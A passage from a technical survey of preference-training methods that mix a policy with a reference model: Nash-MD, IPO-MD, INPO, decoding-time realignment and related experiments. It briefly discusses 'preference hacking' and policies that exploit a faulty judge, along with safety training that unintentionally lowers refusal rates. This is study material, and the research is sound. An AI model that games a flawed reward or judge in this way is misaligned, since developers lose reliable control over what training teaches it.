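In the theorem, the reference's weight also decreases to zero, from 1 at the start to 0.125 in round 14 and 0.01 in round 198. Practical versions usually keep the weight w fixed, in which case the inequality above guarantees only that the divergence eventually falls to about 2w/τ², not to zero. Munos and colleagues left using a decreasing weight in the practical algorithm to future work.

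### Nash-MD-PG

A real model has too many possible responses to compute a win rate for each, so Munos and colleagues also developed a version that works from samples, Nash-MD-PG ("PG" for policy gradient). For each prompt, π writes a response y, and the token-level mixture writes a competing response y′. The preference model compares them, and the update moves the parameters of π in the direction

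∇ log π(y) · [P(y≻y′) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y)/μ(y))].

The symbol ∇ log π(y) stands for the change in parameters that most quickly makes y more likely. The update makes y more likely when the bracket is positive and less likely when it is negative. For example, if the preference model gives y an 80% chance of winning, the first two terms come to 0.3. At τ = 0.008, the penalty cancels this only if log(π(y)/μ(y)) is 37.5, which is an average of 0.75 per token over a 50-token summary.

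Only the opponent's response, y′, comes from the mixture. The update compares π's response with y′ but does not directly change the probability of y′. Training still reinforces responses from π, so if π produces a response that the reference almost never would, and the preference model rates it above y′, the update makes that response more common.

Nash-MD-PG also penalizes divergence from μ, whereas the original algorithm penalizes divergence from the mixture. Munos and colleagues show that this makes little difference for a single gradient step, because the gradient of KL(π‖m), with m held fixed, is w times the gradient of KL(π‖μ). But penalizing divergence from μ lets a developer choose w and τ independently. The method is self-play at w = 0, and the policy trains only against the reference at w = 1.

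### IPO-MD

Calandriello and colleagues applied the same sampler to a different training loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO learns from pairs in which a judge has picked a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻. Its loss for a pair is

[log(π(y⁺)/μ(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/μ(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ)]².

The difference between the two logarithms measures how far training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with the reference. The loss pulls this gap toward 1/(2τ). If the judge prefers y to y′ with probability p, the labels vary, and the gap that minimizes the average loss is (p − 1/2)/τ. This target is finite even if the judge always picks the same response, whereas DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows.

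The original IPO trains on a fixed dataset. In the online version, π generates both responses during training, and Calandriello and colleagues prove that the average update points in the same direction as the self-play update in the penalized game. IPO-MD changes only the sampler, drawing both responses from the mixture. In practice this is again the token-level mixture.

IPO-MD therefore raises and lowers the probabilities of responses that π might seldom write itself. Calandriello and colleagues show that its average update has the same form as Nash-MD-PG's, apart from a constant factor, except that it averages over responses from the mixture instead of responses from π. Both methods have the same resting point, a policy that satisfies

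π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y≻m)/τ),

where m is the mixture of this policy and μ. Raising both sides to the power 1−w and multiplying by μ(y)^w gives

m(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp((1−w) · P(y≻m)/τ).

This is the earlier equilibrium condition with τ/(1−w) in place of τ. Because the equilibrium is unique, the mixture at the resting point is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty. The penalty is 14% stronger at w = 0.125, a third stronger at w = 0.25 and twice as strong at w = 0.5.

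In this sense a fixed sampler weight acts like a stronger penalty, but the result applies to the mixture, not to π. Suppose the reference gives equal probability to the only two responses, A and B. The judge prefers A 80% of the time, and τ is 0.1. A's win rate is 0.3 higher than B's against any opponent, so training makes A exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as B under π, which gives A a probability of 95.3%. At w = 0.5, the mixture gives A a probability of 81.8%, the same as the equilibrium for τ = 0.2. But π still gives A 95.3%, as it would without the mixture. A developer who wants the effect of the stronger penalty in this case would have to release the mixture or raise τ.

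### Two experiments on summarization

Munos and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. The reference was the same model after supervised fine-tuning. The preference model had 3 billion parameters and learned from 92,820 comparisons between summaries. For each comparison between trained models, a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries. The table gives the share of pairs in which it preferred the summary from the model trained with each mixing weight.

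| w | Against self-play | Against RLHF | Against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 50.0% | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.2% | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 14.8% | 94.3% |

Large weights on the reference policy did badly. The model trained only against the reference beat the reference 94.3% of the time, but beat the self-play model only 21.1% of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which the policy adapts too closely to how the preference model compares it with one fixed opponent.

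The evidence that a small weight helps is weaker. At w = 0.125, PaLM 2 preferred the trained model to the self-play model 59.2% of the time, well outside the 2.3-point margin of error. The smaller preference model from training also favored it, with a penalized score of 54.7%. But in PaLM 2's judgments, the advantage almost disappeared at w = 0.25 and returned at 0.375. This uneven pattern may reflect chance differences between training runs, which the margin of error does not cover. The comparison with RLHF is also hard to interpret, because the RLHF model used a reward model and a different τ. Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that one method was better.

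Calandriello and colleagues' experiment used the same sizes of policy and preference model, with prompts from a dataset of news articles. They tuned τ separately for each method, chose between w = 0.125 and w = 0.25 for the methods with a mixture, and trained each method three times with its best settings. PaLM 2 rated online IPO's outputs above IPO-MD's 51.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across the nine pairings of runs. This difference is too small to separate the two methods, so adding the mixture to IPO had no measurable benefit.

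The loss seems to have mattered more than the sampler. IPO-MD beat Nash-MD-PG 60.8% of the time, although both used a mixture, and Nash-MD-PG was about even with an online version of DPO without a mixture (48.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points). Munos and colleagues suggest that differences in tuning could explain some of the disagreement between the two experiments. Since the later experiment tuned each method and repeated its runs, it is probably the better guide to whether the mixture improves summaries.

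Both experiments asked a language model which of two summaries was better. Neither measured safety, which can improve or worsen as a policy learns to write better summaries.

### Nash-MD in the TRL library

Developers can run Nash-MD with TRL, an open-source library for training language models. Hugging Face's documentation page *Nash-MD Trainer* described the following setup in 2024. The developer supplies prompts, a model to train, and either a reward model or a judge that compares pairs of responses. If the developer omits a reference model, the software creates one with the same architecture as the model being trained. During training, the software logs the average scores of the model's responses and of the mixture's, so the developer can see whether the model is starting to outscore the mixture.

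The mixing weight defaults to 0.5. This is higher than the weights that did best in Munos and colleagues' experiment, where 0.5 was no better than self-play. A developer can also supply a list of weights, one for each pass through the data, to approximate the fading weight in the theorem. The documentation calls the setting a "logit mixture coefficient for the model and reference model" but does not specify which of the two it multiplies. This makes no difference at 0.5, but a developer who changes the weight would need to check the code.

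Using a reward model with this trainer removes part of the reason for treating training as a game, because a single reward cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The mixture can still make the competing responses more varied or more similar to the reward model's training data.

### Later methods that keep, move or drop the mixture

Sampling from the mixture means running two models for every token, and several later methods look for ways to avoid it.

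| Method | Source of the compared responses | What the update stays near |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | One from π, one from the mixture | μ |
| Online IPO | Both from π | μ |
| IPO-MD | Both from the mixture | μ |
| MTPO | Both from π | μ |
| MTPO-τ | The mixture | μ |
| INPO | Both from π | A mixture of μ and the previous policy |
| Nash Prox | Both from π | μ and a slowly updated copy of π |

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested training with and without the mixture on whole conversations. One model, playing a teacher, explained a topic to another playing a student, and a judge compared complete conversations. MTPO (multi-turn preference optimization) uses self-play, and MTPO-τ adds the mixture. Over three training runs each, the judge preferred MTPO-τ to MTPO 56.1% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that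 the mixture helps by adding randomness. As π becomes more predictable, its two conversations become nearly identical, and comparing them provides little information. If so, the benefit comes from variety rather than specifically from closeness to the reference, and other ways of adding variety might work as well.

The same work gives a reason not to rely on the mixture when the judge is poor. Shani and colleagues also trained models on judgments of single turns, which were inaccurate because one turn's effect on a conversation is hard to predict. With this feedback, the judge of whole conversations preferred Nash-MD to ordinary RLHF only 37.2% of the time. They attribute this to Nash-MD optimizing the faulty preferences harder, while RLHF stayed closer to the reference. The experiments used models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters, but the published 3-billion comparison left out MTPO,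 so it does not isolate the mixture's effect at that size.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, keep the mixture but do not sample from it. Their method, INPO, aims for a new policy proportional to

m(y) · exp(η · P(y≻π)).

This differs from Nash-MD only in the opponent, which is π instead of the mixture. The policy writes both responses, and a loss like IPO's compares how likely they are under the new policy and under m. The loss needs only the difference

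log m(y) − log m(y′) = (1−w) · [log π(y) − log π(y′)] + w · [log μ(y) − log μ(y′)].

The normalizer Z cancels, so INPO can use the exact sequence-level mixture, which Nash-MD-PG can only approximate token by token. However, the judge no longer evaluates responses from the mixture, and the convergence guarantee is weaker. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of 32C²/(τ²(T+1)), where C is the larger of 1 and τ times the largest log ratio between the policy and the reference. With τ = 0.008 and a largest log ratio of 1,000, which long responses could reach, this bound is 256 times Nash-MD's.

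INPO was also tested on a larger model, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3-8B. It reached a 42.6% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following that corrects for response length, and 37.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. Zhang and colleagues report a relative improvement of at least 27.7% over earlier online methods. A method can therefore do well without sampling from the mixture, but these results don't show whether sampling from it would have done better.

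In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) also sample only from π. They prove that self-play converges if the KL penalty is strong enough, but they do not establish whether it is stable with a weaker one. To address this, they add a second KL penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. The two penalties add up to a single penalty for moving away from a geometric mixture, so the mixture is again part of the objective but is not used for sampling. The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the recent version of the policy with a running average of its parameters.

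In tests with Gemma-3-4B, Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons against online IPO and 53.4% against online DPO, as judged by a larger Gemma model. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of these tests because they estimated that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours, mainly because of sampling from the mixture. Four of them had helped write TRL's Nash-MD trainer, so they were in a good position to estimate this. They did test Nash-MD in small artificial games, where Nash Prox came closer to the equilibrium than Nash-MD did.

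A related method, COMAL, replaces the reference with the newest policy after solving each penalized game. It is meant to reach the equilibrium of the game without a penalty, so it suits developers who want the policy that people most prefer, but not those who want to stay near a particular reference.

In June 2026, Koriyama and Liang proved that a version of mirror descent converges to the equilibrium exponentially fast, whereas Nash-MD's bound shrinks at a rate of 1/T. Each update still uses a geometric mixture with the reference, and they know of no way to guarantee this speed for all preferences without one. But they show that the mixture is unnecessary when preferences are close enough to fitting a single scale, where how close is enough depends on the penalty strength τ. In the example where A, B and C beat one another in a circle two-thirds of the time, their condition requires τ to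 be greater than 1/6. A developer can therefore use simpler updates if preferences are nearly consistent or the penalty is strong, but the mixture is more valuable when preferences are strongly circular and the penalty is weak.

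## Whether training on mixture samples keeps the model near the reference

At the level of whole responses, a geometric mixture is closer to the reference than the current policy is. Whether a policy trained on samples from the mixture also stays close depends on how training uses those samples. In Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD, the mixture only supplies text for a judge to compare. In other methods, the mixture is itself the policy that is rewarded, or a teacher that a single model is trained to copy.

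### The mixture as a source of data

Suppose there are only two responses, one flawed and one sound, and a faulty judge gives the flawed one a reward of 1 and the sound one a reward of 0. The reference gives the flawed response 1% of the time. If training treats samples from the mixture as if they were the policy's own, the logit of response y under π changes at a rate proportional to

m(y) · [r(y) − average reward under m].

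This is positive for the flawed response whenever the mixture can produce both responses, so π keeps moving toward always giving the flawed one. The mixing weight w changes only the speed. At w = 0.5, when π gives the flawed response half the time, learning is three times slower than it would be with π's own samples. When π gives it 99% of the time, learning is 25 times faster than with π's own samples, because the mixture produces both responses equally often and the judge can keep comparing them. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.2, the best policy would instead give the flawed response 60% of the time.

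Losses that compare pairs of responses leave even more room for drift. For a given pair, the DPO or IPO loss depends only on how much more likely the policy makes the winner than the loser, relative to μ. Suppose μ gives the winner 40%, the loser 40% and all other responses 20%. A policy that gives them 60%, 20% and 20% has the same loss as one that gives them 3%, 1% and 96%. The KL divergence from μ is 0.10 for the first policy and 1.39 for the second.

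Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Unintentional Unalignment* and called it likelihood displacement. The loss falls, but the preferred responses become less likely on average, so other responses must become more likely. This happened even with a single training prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" over ten runs fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

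The cause is how a model computes logits. It multiplies an internal vector representing the text so far by a vector for each token. DPO pushes the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may favor a quite different token.

For example, suppose the token vectors are single numbers: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is 1, so each unit of movement raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 1 and 2. If the model starts at 5% "Yes", 85% "No" and 10% "Never", two units of movement take it to 76%, 24% and 0.4%. "No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, as intended, but the model now answers "Yes" most of the time.

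The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to each unsafe prompt, labeled refusals as better, and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the models were often trained to prefer one refusal over another.

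This is strong evidence that training on data close to the reference does not guarantee that the model stays close to it. The pairs came from the starting model, which is the usual reference, so they were as close to it as samples from a mixture with w = 1. DPO's loss also measures changes relative to a reference. Neither the data nor the loss kept the model close to its original behavior.

A clearer contrast within each pair helped. Razin and colleagues scored how similar the model's internal vectors were for the two responses and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also kept refusal rates from falling, but raised them less. Human-labeled responses caused no displacement either, even though they came from a range of other models rather than the starting model. A sampler that pulls both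 responses toward a reference that nearly always refuses could make the problem worse by producing more pairs of refusals.

### Errors that the mixture rarely produces

The pairs in that experiment stayed fixed during training. A method that keeps generating new responses can catch a new harmful behavior, but only if the sampler produces it often enough for the judge to mark it down.

In the earlier three-response example, π gave the harmful response 40% of the time and the mixture at w = 0.5 gave it 3.7% of the time. The judge would see it about 11 times less often in samples from the mixture than in samples from π. If the reference gave it only one time in a million, the judge would see it about 330 times less often. This rarity protects training when the judge overrates the harmful response, but slows correction when the judge rates it accurately. The slowdown affects IPO-MD more than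 Nash-MD-PG, because both of IPO-MD's responses come from the mixture rather than directly from π.

Researchers in imitation learning met a similar problem earlier. A system trained only on an expert's actions learns little about recovering from its own mistakes, because the expert rarely makes them. With DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), the learner acts and the expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites that work as a seminal demonstration that learning from one's own behavior can give better results than learning from a fixed dataset, even when the same expert supervises both.

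In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) found it useful to sample on both sides of the current policy π. In some of their training pairs, both responses come from π. In the others, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π^(1/2) · μ^(1/2) and the other from one proportional to π^(3/2) · μ^(−1/2). These are geometric mixtures with w = 0.5 and w = −0.5, and the negative weight exaggerates whatever distinguishes π from μ.

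The design follows from the shape of DPO's loss. The strength of an update depends on the slope of the logistic function at x, where x is the gap between the rewards that the policy implies for two responses. That slope is 1/(2 + e^x + e^−x), so pairs with large gaps produce weak updates, even when the gap is wrong. Sampling pairs in proportion to 2 + e^x + e^−x compensates for this. The 2 corresponds to ordinary pairs, and the two exponentials to pairs with one response from each side. In an idealized setting with exact updates, Shi and colleagues prove that the error after T updates is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1), compared with 0.588^T for uniform sampling. After five updates, these bounds are about 0.0000002 and 0.07.

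The practical gains were much smaller. After three rounds of training on a safety dataset, the model beat the reference on 80.7% of test prompts, compared with 78.3% when every training pair came from π and 73.3% when every pair came from the reference. On a second dataset, the lead over training on π's pairs was only 0.9 points, less than the variation between runs. The same reward model labeled the training pairs and scored the results, so these experiments don't show whether people would prefer the outputs.

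In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) compared this sampler with the simpler method of drawing responses with equal probability from the starting model and from an existing dataset of other models' responses. The simpler method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.6 to 3.4 points higher in every combination of two models and two datasets. The better source also depended on the task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pairs from the starting model did better on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), while pairs from other models did better on creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3).

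In another study of preference data, *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the most effective pairs had one response from the starting model and one from another model. Training on these pairs gave average scores 1.4 points higher than training on pairs from other models only, and 2.6 points higher than training on pairs from the starting model only. Results also depended on which source supplied the preferred response. The average on three benchmarks was 29.4 when either source could supply it, 23.4 when the starting model always did, and 15.9 when the starting model always supplied the rejected response. He and colleagues attribute the last result to DPO systematically suppressing the model's own outputs.

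Both studies treat samples from the starting model as on-policy, meaning generated by the policy itself. That model is usually also the reference μ, so their results suggest that training only on data from near μ is often not the best choice. However, the studies measured benchmark performance rather than distance from μ.

### Evidence that a policy's own samples limit drift

Training on the policy's own samples can limit drift even when the loss has no reference term. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning to GRPO with no KL penalty, using the same prompts for both. At similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

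Their explanation is that a policy can reinforce only what it already produces. In the three-response example, the reference gives the plain response 90% of the time, the better one 9.9% and the harmful one 0.1%. If a judge accepts only the better and harmful responses, discarding rejected samples from the reference leaves 99% better responses and 1% harmful ones, with a KL divergence from μ of 2.30. No other policy that always passes the judge is closer to μ. A dataset with equal numbers of better and harmful responses would also teach a policy to pass every time, but with a divergence of 3.92. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions with pass-or-fail rewards, policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy that always passes.

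The closest such policy can still be far from the reference. If the judge accepted only the harmful response, the closest policy would always give that response, and its divergence from the reference would be 6.9. The tendency to stay close therefore offers little protection when the judge gives its highest rewards to bad behavior.

Further tests suggest that the source of the samples matters more than whether training also uses wrong answers. On science questions, training only on the policy's own correct answers caused about as little drift as GRPO, while a method that used both correct and incorrect answers from elsewhere behaved like supervised fine-tuning. But in a small digit-labeling task, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So supervised training on data from outside the policy can keep a model close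 to the reference if the data is chosen well.

The best predictor of how much the models forgot was KL(μ‖π) measured on the new task, the reverse of the usual penalty. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study methods that, like a mixture sampler, keep generating new data from a policy other than the one being trained. Their results don't establish whether adding the reference to the sampler would reduce drift further or weaken the effect.

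### Rewarding the mixture itself

Gan and Zhu make the mixture the policy that earns the reward. Their method builds logit averaging into GRPO and has no KL penalty. As in their comparison of averages, the reference is fine-tuned on worked examples, and the trainable model starts as a chat model. Each training step works as follows:

1. For each question, average the two models' logits at every token to generate eight responses.
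2. Give a response a reward of 1 if it has the right answer in the required format, and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation. If two of the eight responses are right, each right one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
4. Update only the trainable model, so that the mixture makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. A limit on the change in the mixture's token probabilities keeps each update small.

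In the basic version, the reference's weight w stays at 0.5. An adaptive version updates w after each step using 100 validation problems. The new weight is 1/(1 + exp(−(s − 25)/35)), where s is the number of problems that only the mixture solves minus the number that only the trainable model solves. The weight is 0.5 when s is 25 and 0.73 when s is 60. When mixing neither helps nor hurts, s is 0 and the reference still gets a weight of 0.33. The validation step adds about 10% to the compute used to generate responses.

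Gan and Zhu tested the fixed version on MATH (competition mathematics), cn_k12 (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions), using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On 500 held-out problems for each dataset, it was at least as accurate as GRPO with a KL penalty in all nine combinations of dataset and model size. The adaptive version did about as well as the fixed one on MATH and ended slightly ahead on MMLU with the 3-billion-parameter model. When the original chat model replaced the fine-tuned reference on cn_k12, accuracy started much lower and never caught up, so the gains seem to depend on what the reference contributes.

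The comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing, because the GRPO baseline started from the fine-tuned model while the trainable model in the mixture started from the chat model. The experiments also used only one nonzero penalty strength, 0.01. The mixture needs two models to generate each answer.

A more basic problem is that training can cancel the reference's influence. Let z be the trainable logits and z_ref the reference's. The mixture's logits are (1−w) · z + w · z_ref. To give the mixture any desired logits z*, the trainable model only needs to produce

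z = (z* − w · z_ref)/(1−w).

If the trainable model is flexible enough, the mixture can become any policy that ordinary training could reach, including one far from the reference. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective discourages this.

Cancellation pushes the trainable model further from the reference than the mixture is. Subtracting z_ref from both sides of the formula gives

z − z_ref = (z* − z_ref)/(1−w),

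so at w = 0.5 the trainable model's logits differ from the reference's by twice as much as the mixture's do. In the "yes", "no" and "maybe" example, the reference's logits were 2, 1 and 0, and training favored 2, 1 and 3. For the mixture to reach these at w = 0.5, the trainable logits must be 2, 1 and 6. The trainable model alone then answers "maybe" 97.6% of the time, with a KL divergence from μ of 2.24, compared with 66.5% and 1.00 for the mixture.

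Gan and Zhu do not report how far either policy moved from the reference, so it is unknown how much cancellation happens in practice. Training is finite and updates are small, so the reference probably has a lasting effect on which responses the mixture produces first. But they suggest that the new structure may let the trainable model compensate more freely for the reference's deficiencies. They also suspect that the fixed and adaptive versions performed alike because the trainable model came to dominate.

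It therefore matters whether people use the mixture or the trainable model alone. The main accuracy results are for the mixture, but both versions of the algorithm output only the trainable model. A separate test, with 200 problems per combination, scored the trainable model alone after training with the fixed weight.

| Dataset | Parameters | Format, reference | Format, trainable | Solved, reference | Solved, trainable |
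|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5B | 91.0% | 63.0% | 39.5% | 53.0% |
| MATH | 3B | 95.0% | 90.5% | 59.0% | 76.5% |
| MATH | 7B | 96.5% | 94.5% | 68.5% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 1.5B | 100% | 94.5% | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| MMLU | 3B | 100% | 99.0% | 48.0% | 57.5% |
| MMLU | 7B | 100% | 98.5% | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| cn_k12 | 1.5B | 81.5% | 28.5% | 27.5% | 21.0% |
| cn_k12 | 3B | 87.0% | 78.5% | 37.5% | 56.0% |
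| cn_k12 | 7B | 84.0% | 92.5% | 58.5% | 68.5% |

The trainable model usually solved more problems than the reference but followed the format less reliably, especially at the smallest size. In one example, it correctly found that a circle's radius was 5 but never put the answer in the required box. The reference made an algebra mistake and boxed 6, and the mixture boxed 5. The trainable model seems to have had less need to learn formatting because the reference supplied it. If the reference supplied refusals or other safety behavior in the same way, a developer could lose that behavior by releasing the trainable model alone.

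### Copying the mixture into one model

When a model learns to copy a fixed mixture, it can reduce the loss only by moving toward the mixture, so cancellation is not a problem. If π could copy its own mixture with μ exactly, every difference between the logits of π and μ would be multiplied by 1−w. Three rounds of this at w = 0.5 would leave an eighth of the original difference. In this case, training on data near the reference does keep the model near it.

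Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, use a mixture as a teacher. They start with a reference model and a version of it already trained with reinforcement learning. At each token, they combine the two models' logits to form a target distribution. They then train a single model, which starts as a copy of the reference, to minimize its KL divergence from that target.

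In the main experiment, the reference was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and the trained version was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which gives shorter and more accurate answers. Copying took 200 steps on mathematics data, whereas the original reinforcement learning had taken 3,800 GPU-hours. A negative w in the table means the teacher is further from the reference than the trained model is, in the same direction.

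| Model | w | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 30.0% | 80.2% | 0% |
| Copy of mixture | 0.5 | 38.3% | 83.7% | 17.4% |
| Trained model | 0 | 37.5% | 85.2% | 33.9% |
| Copy of mixture | −0.5 | 41.3% | 85.2% | 37.5% |
| Copy of mixture | −1 | 37.5% | 85.0% | 42.1% |
| Copy of mixture | −9 | 29.6% | 81.6% | 50.8% |

At w = 0.5, the copy's answer length and MATH-500 accuracy were both between those of the other two models, which suggests that one model can learn an intermediate policy. AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences in that column mean little. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and length but not divergence from the reference. Training used only mathematics, so the results provide little evidence about how close the copy would be to the mixture on other subjects.

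In 2023, Gu, Dong and colleagues published MiniLLM, an earlier method that mixes a teacher into the sampling process. It trains a small model to imitate a large one, the teacher. To stop the small model from exploiting flaws in the teacher's scores, MiniLLM draws each token of the training text from an arithmetic mixture of the two models and reweights the updates to account for the change in sampling.

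Zhang, Hans and colleagues (2026) describe a version for reinforcement learning that combines the logits of a student and an expert teacher at every token. They aim to help the student learn rather than to keep it near a reference. A student that trains only on its own attempts can get stuck on hard problems because every attempt earns zero reward, while one that trains only on the teacher's answers does not explore for itself. The student learns from attempts sampled from the mixture, but it is not trained to copy the mixture.

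The method has two features that weaken any anchoring effect. One is an importance correction, which in its standard form multiplies each response's update by π(y)/m(y). Averaged over samples from the mixture, the corrected update is exactly what sampling from π would give:

Σ m(y) · [π(y)/m(y)] · update(y) = Σ π(y) · update(y).

A full correction therefore removes the mixture's effect on the average update, though the mixture still affects which responses appear in each batch. The correction can also make training noisy. In the three-response example at w = 0.5, the harmful response would get a weight of about 11, or about 330 if the reference produced it one time in a million. Capping the weights reduces the noise but keeps some of the mixture's influence. The other feature is a mixing weight that decays during training, so the student gradually returns to learning from its own samples.

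### KL penalties in recent recipes

Many recent open recipes for training reasoning models have shrunk the KL penalty or dropped it. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of settings for reproducing published methods in TRL, gives a penalty strength of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, and zero for DAPO, GSPO, Dr. GRPO, GMPO and Lite PPO. All seven date from 2025. Where the penalty remains, it is weak. GRPO applies it at each token, so at a strength of 0.001 a divergence of 0.1 produces a penalty of 0.0001, while the scaled rewards are typically around 1.

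These recipes mostly use rules to check answers, the setting where Ackermann and colleagues found that a penalty did not help. The list is therefore poor evidence that developers can safely drop the penalty when a reward model or another language model judges the answers. The recipes still limit the size of each update, but many small updates can add up to a large change.

Methods that learn from fixed preference pairs more often keep a reference. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with nine of its variants. Seven of the ten use the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, while CPO, ORPO and SimPO use none. CPO and ORPO instead add a supervised loss on the preferred responses, the same kind of term that kept refusal rates from falling in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

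## Mixing with the reference when text is generated

A developer can also apply the token-level mixture when the trained model generates text, without changing training. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) uses the same mixing weight w at every token, which approximates retraining with a different KL penalty. Anchored Decoding instead limits how far each token's distribution may move from the reference and calculates the w that meets this limit. This caps the divergence of the whole response.

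### Why a fixed weight acts like a different penalty

DeRa rests on a theorem that Liu and colleagues derive from the solution of the penalized objective. Suppose training with penalty strength τ has reached the exact optimum, π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). Raising both sides to the power 1−w and multiplying by μ(y)^w gives

π(y)^(1−w) · μ(y)^w ∝ μ(y) · exp((1−w) · r(y)/τ).

The right-hand side is the optimal policy for a penalty of τ/(1−w). The optimal policy for any penalty strength is therefore a geometric mixture of the reference and any one trained optimum, and a developer can move between these policies without knowing the reward. For example, halving the trained model's weight from 1 to 0.5 doubles the penalty.

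In the "yes", "no" and "maybe" example, training at τ = 1 gave logits of 2, 1 and 3, and the reference's logits were 2, 1 and 0. At w = 2/3, the weighted averages are 2, 1 and 1, so "maybe" has a probability of 0.21, the same as if training had used τ = 3.

Real training never reaches the exact optimum, but any policy is optimal for the reward that it implies, τ · log(π(y)/μ(y)), so the mixture is optimal for that reward under a stronger penalty. This implied reward includes whatever errors the policy learned. A fixed weight shrinks the good and bad changes from training by the same factor.

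The theorem also concerns whole responses, while DeRa averages logits token by token. How well it imitates retraining is therefore a question for experiments.

### Tests against retrained models

Liu and colleagues trained models at τ = 0.1, mixed them with their references, and compared the mixtures with models retrained at other penalty strengths. In the simplest test, a small model summarized news articles and lost a point for each summary whose length fell outside 40 to 50. The mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar length distributions. With weaker penalties, both hit the target more often, but a larger model judged their summaries to be worse.

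A harder test used Reddit posts, a learned reward model and penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. When PaLM 2 compared summaries of 1,000 posts, the win rates of the mixtures and the retrained models generally agreed, and both indicated that τ = 0.1 had been too strong. Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model assigned a higher average log probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the alternative. On this measure, the mixtures matched the retrained models when the trained model's weight was small, but the gap grew as the weight increased.

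The most practical result came from Zephyr-7b, an open chat model trained with DPO at τ = 0.1. Mixtures at different weights suggested that w = 0.5 would reduce conversation quality only slightly, so Liu and colleagues retrained the model with a stronger penalty, τ = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 30.0%, compared with 12.7% for the original and 36.5% for the reference. The stronger penalty thus kept most of the benefit of preference training and avoided most of the loss in mathematical accuracy.

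A developer can use DeRa's mixtures to find a promising penalty and then retrain once with it. This is a good use for DeRa, because mixing doubles the computation needed for every response, which the retrained model avoids. Training a single model to imitate the mixture or averaging the two models' parameters also avoids the extra computation, but both change the policy somewhat.

### Giving the trained model a weight above one

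The formula also allows negative values of w. At w = −1, the trained model has a weight of 2 and the reference a weight of −1, which corresponds to halving the penalty.

Zhu and colleagues tried this with four models trained with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, in percent.

| Model | AlpacaEval, w = 0 | AlpacaEval, w = −1 | Arena-Hard, w = 0 | Arena-Hard, w = −1 |
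|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 11.4 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 20.2 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 8.4 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 25.2 | 36.5 | 45.5 | 58.0 |

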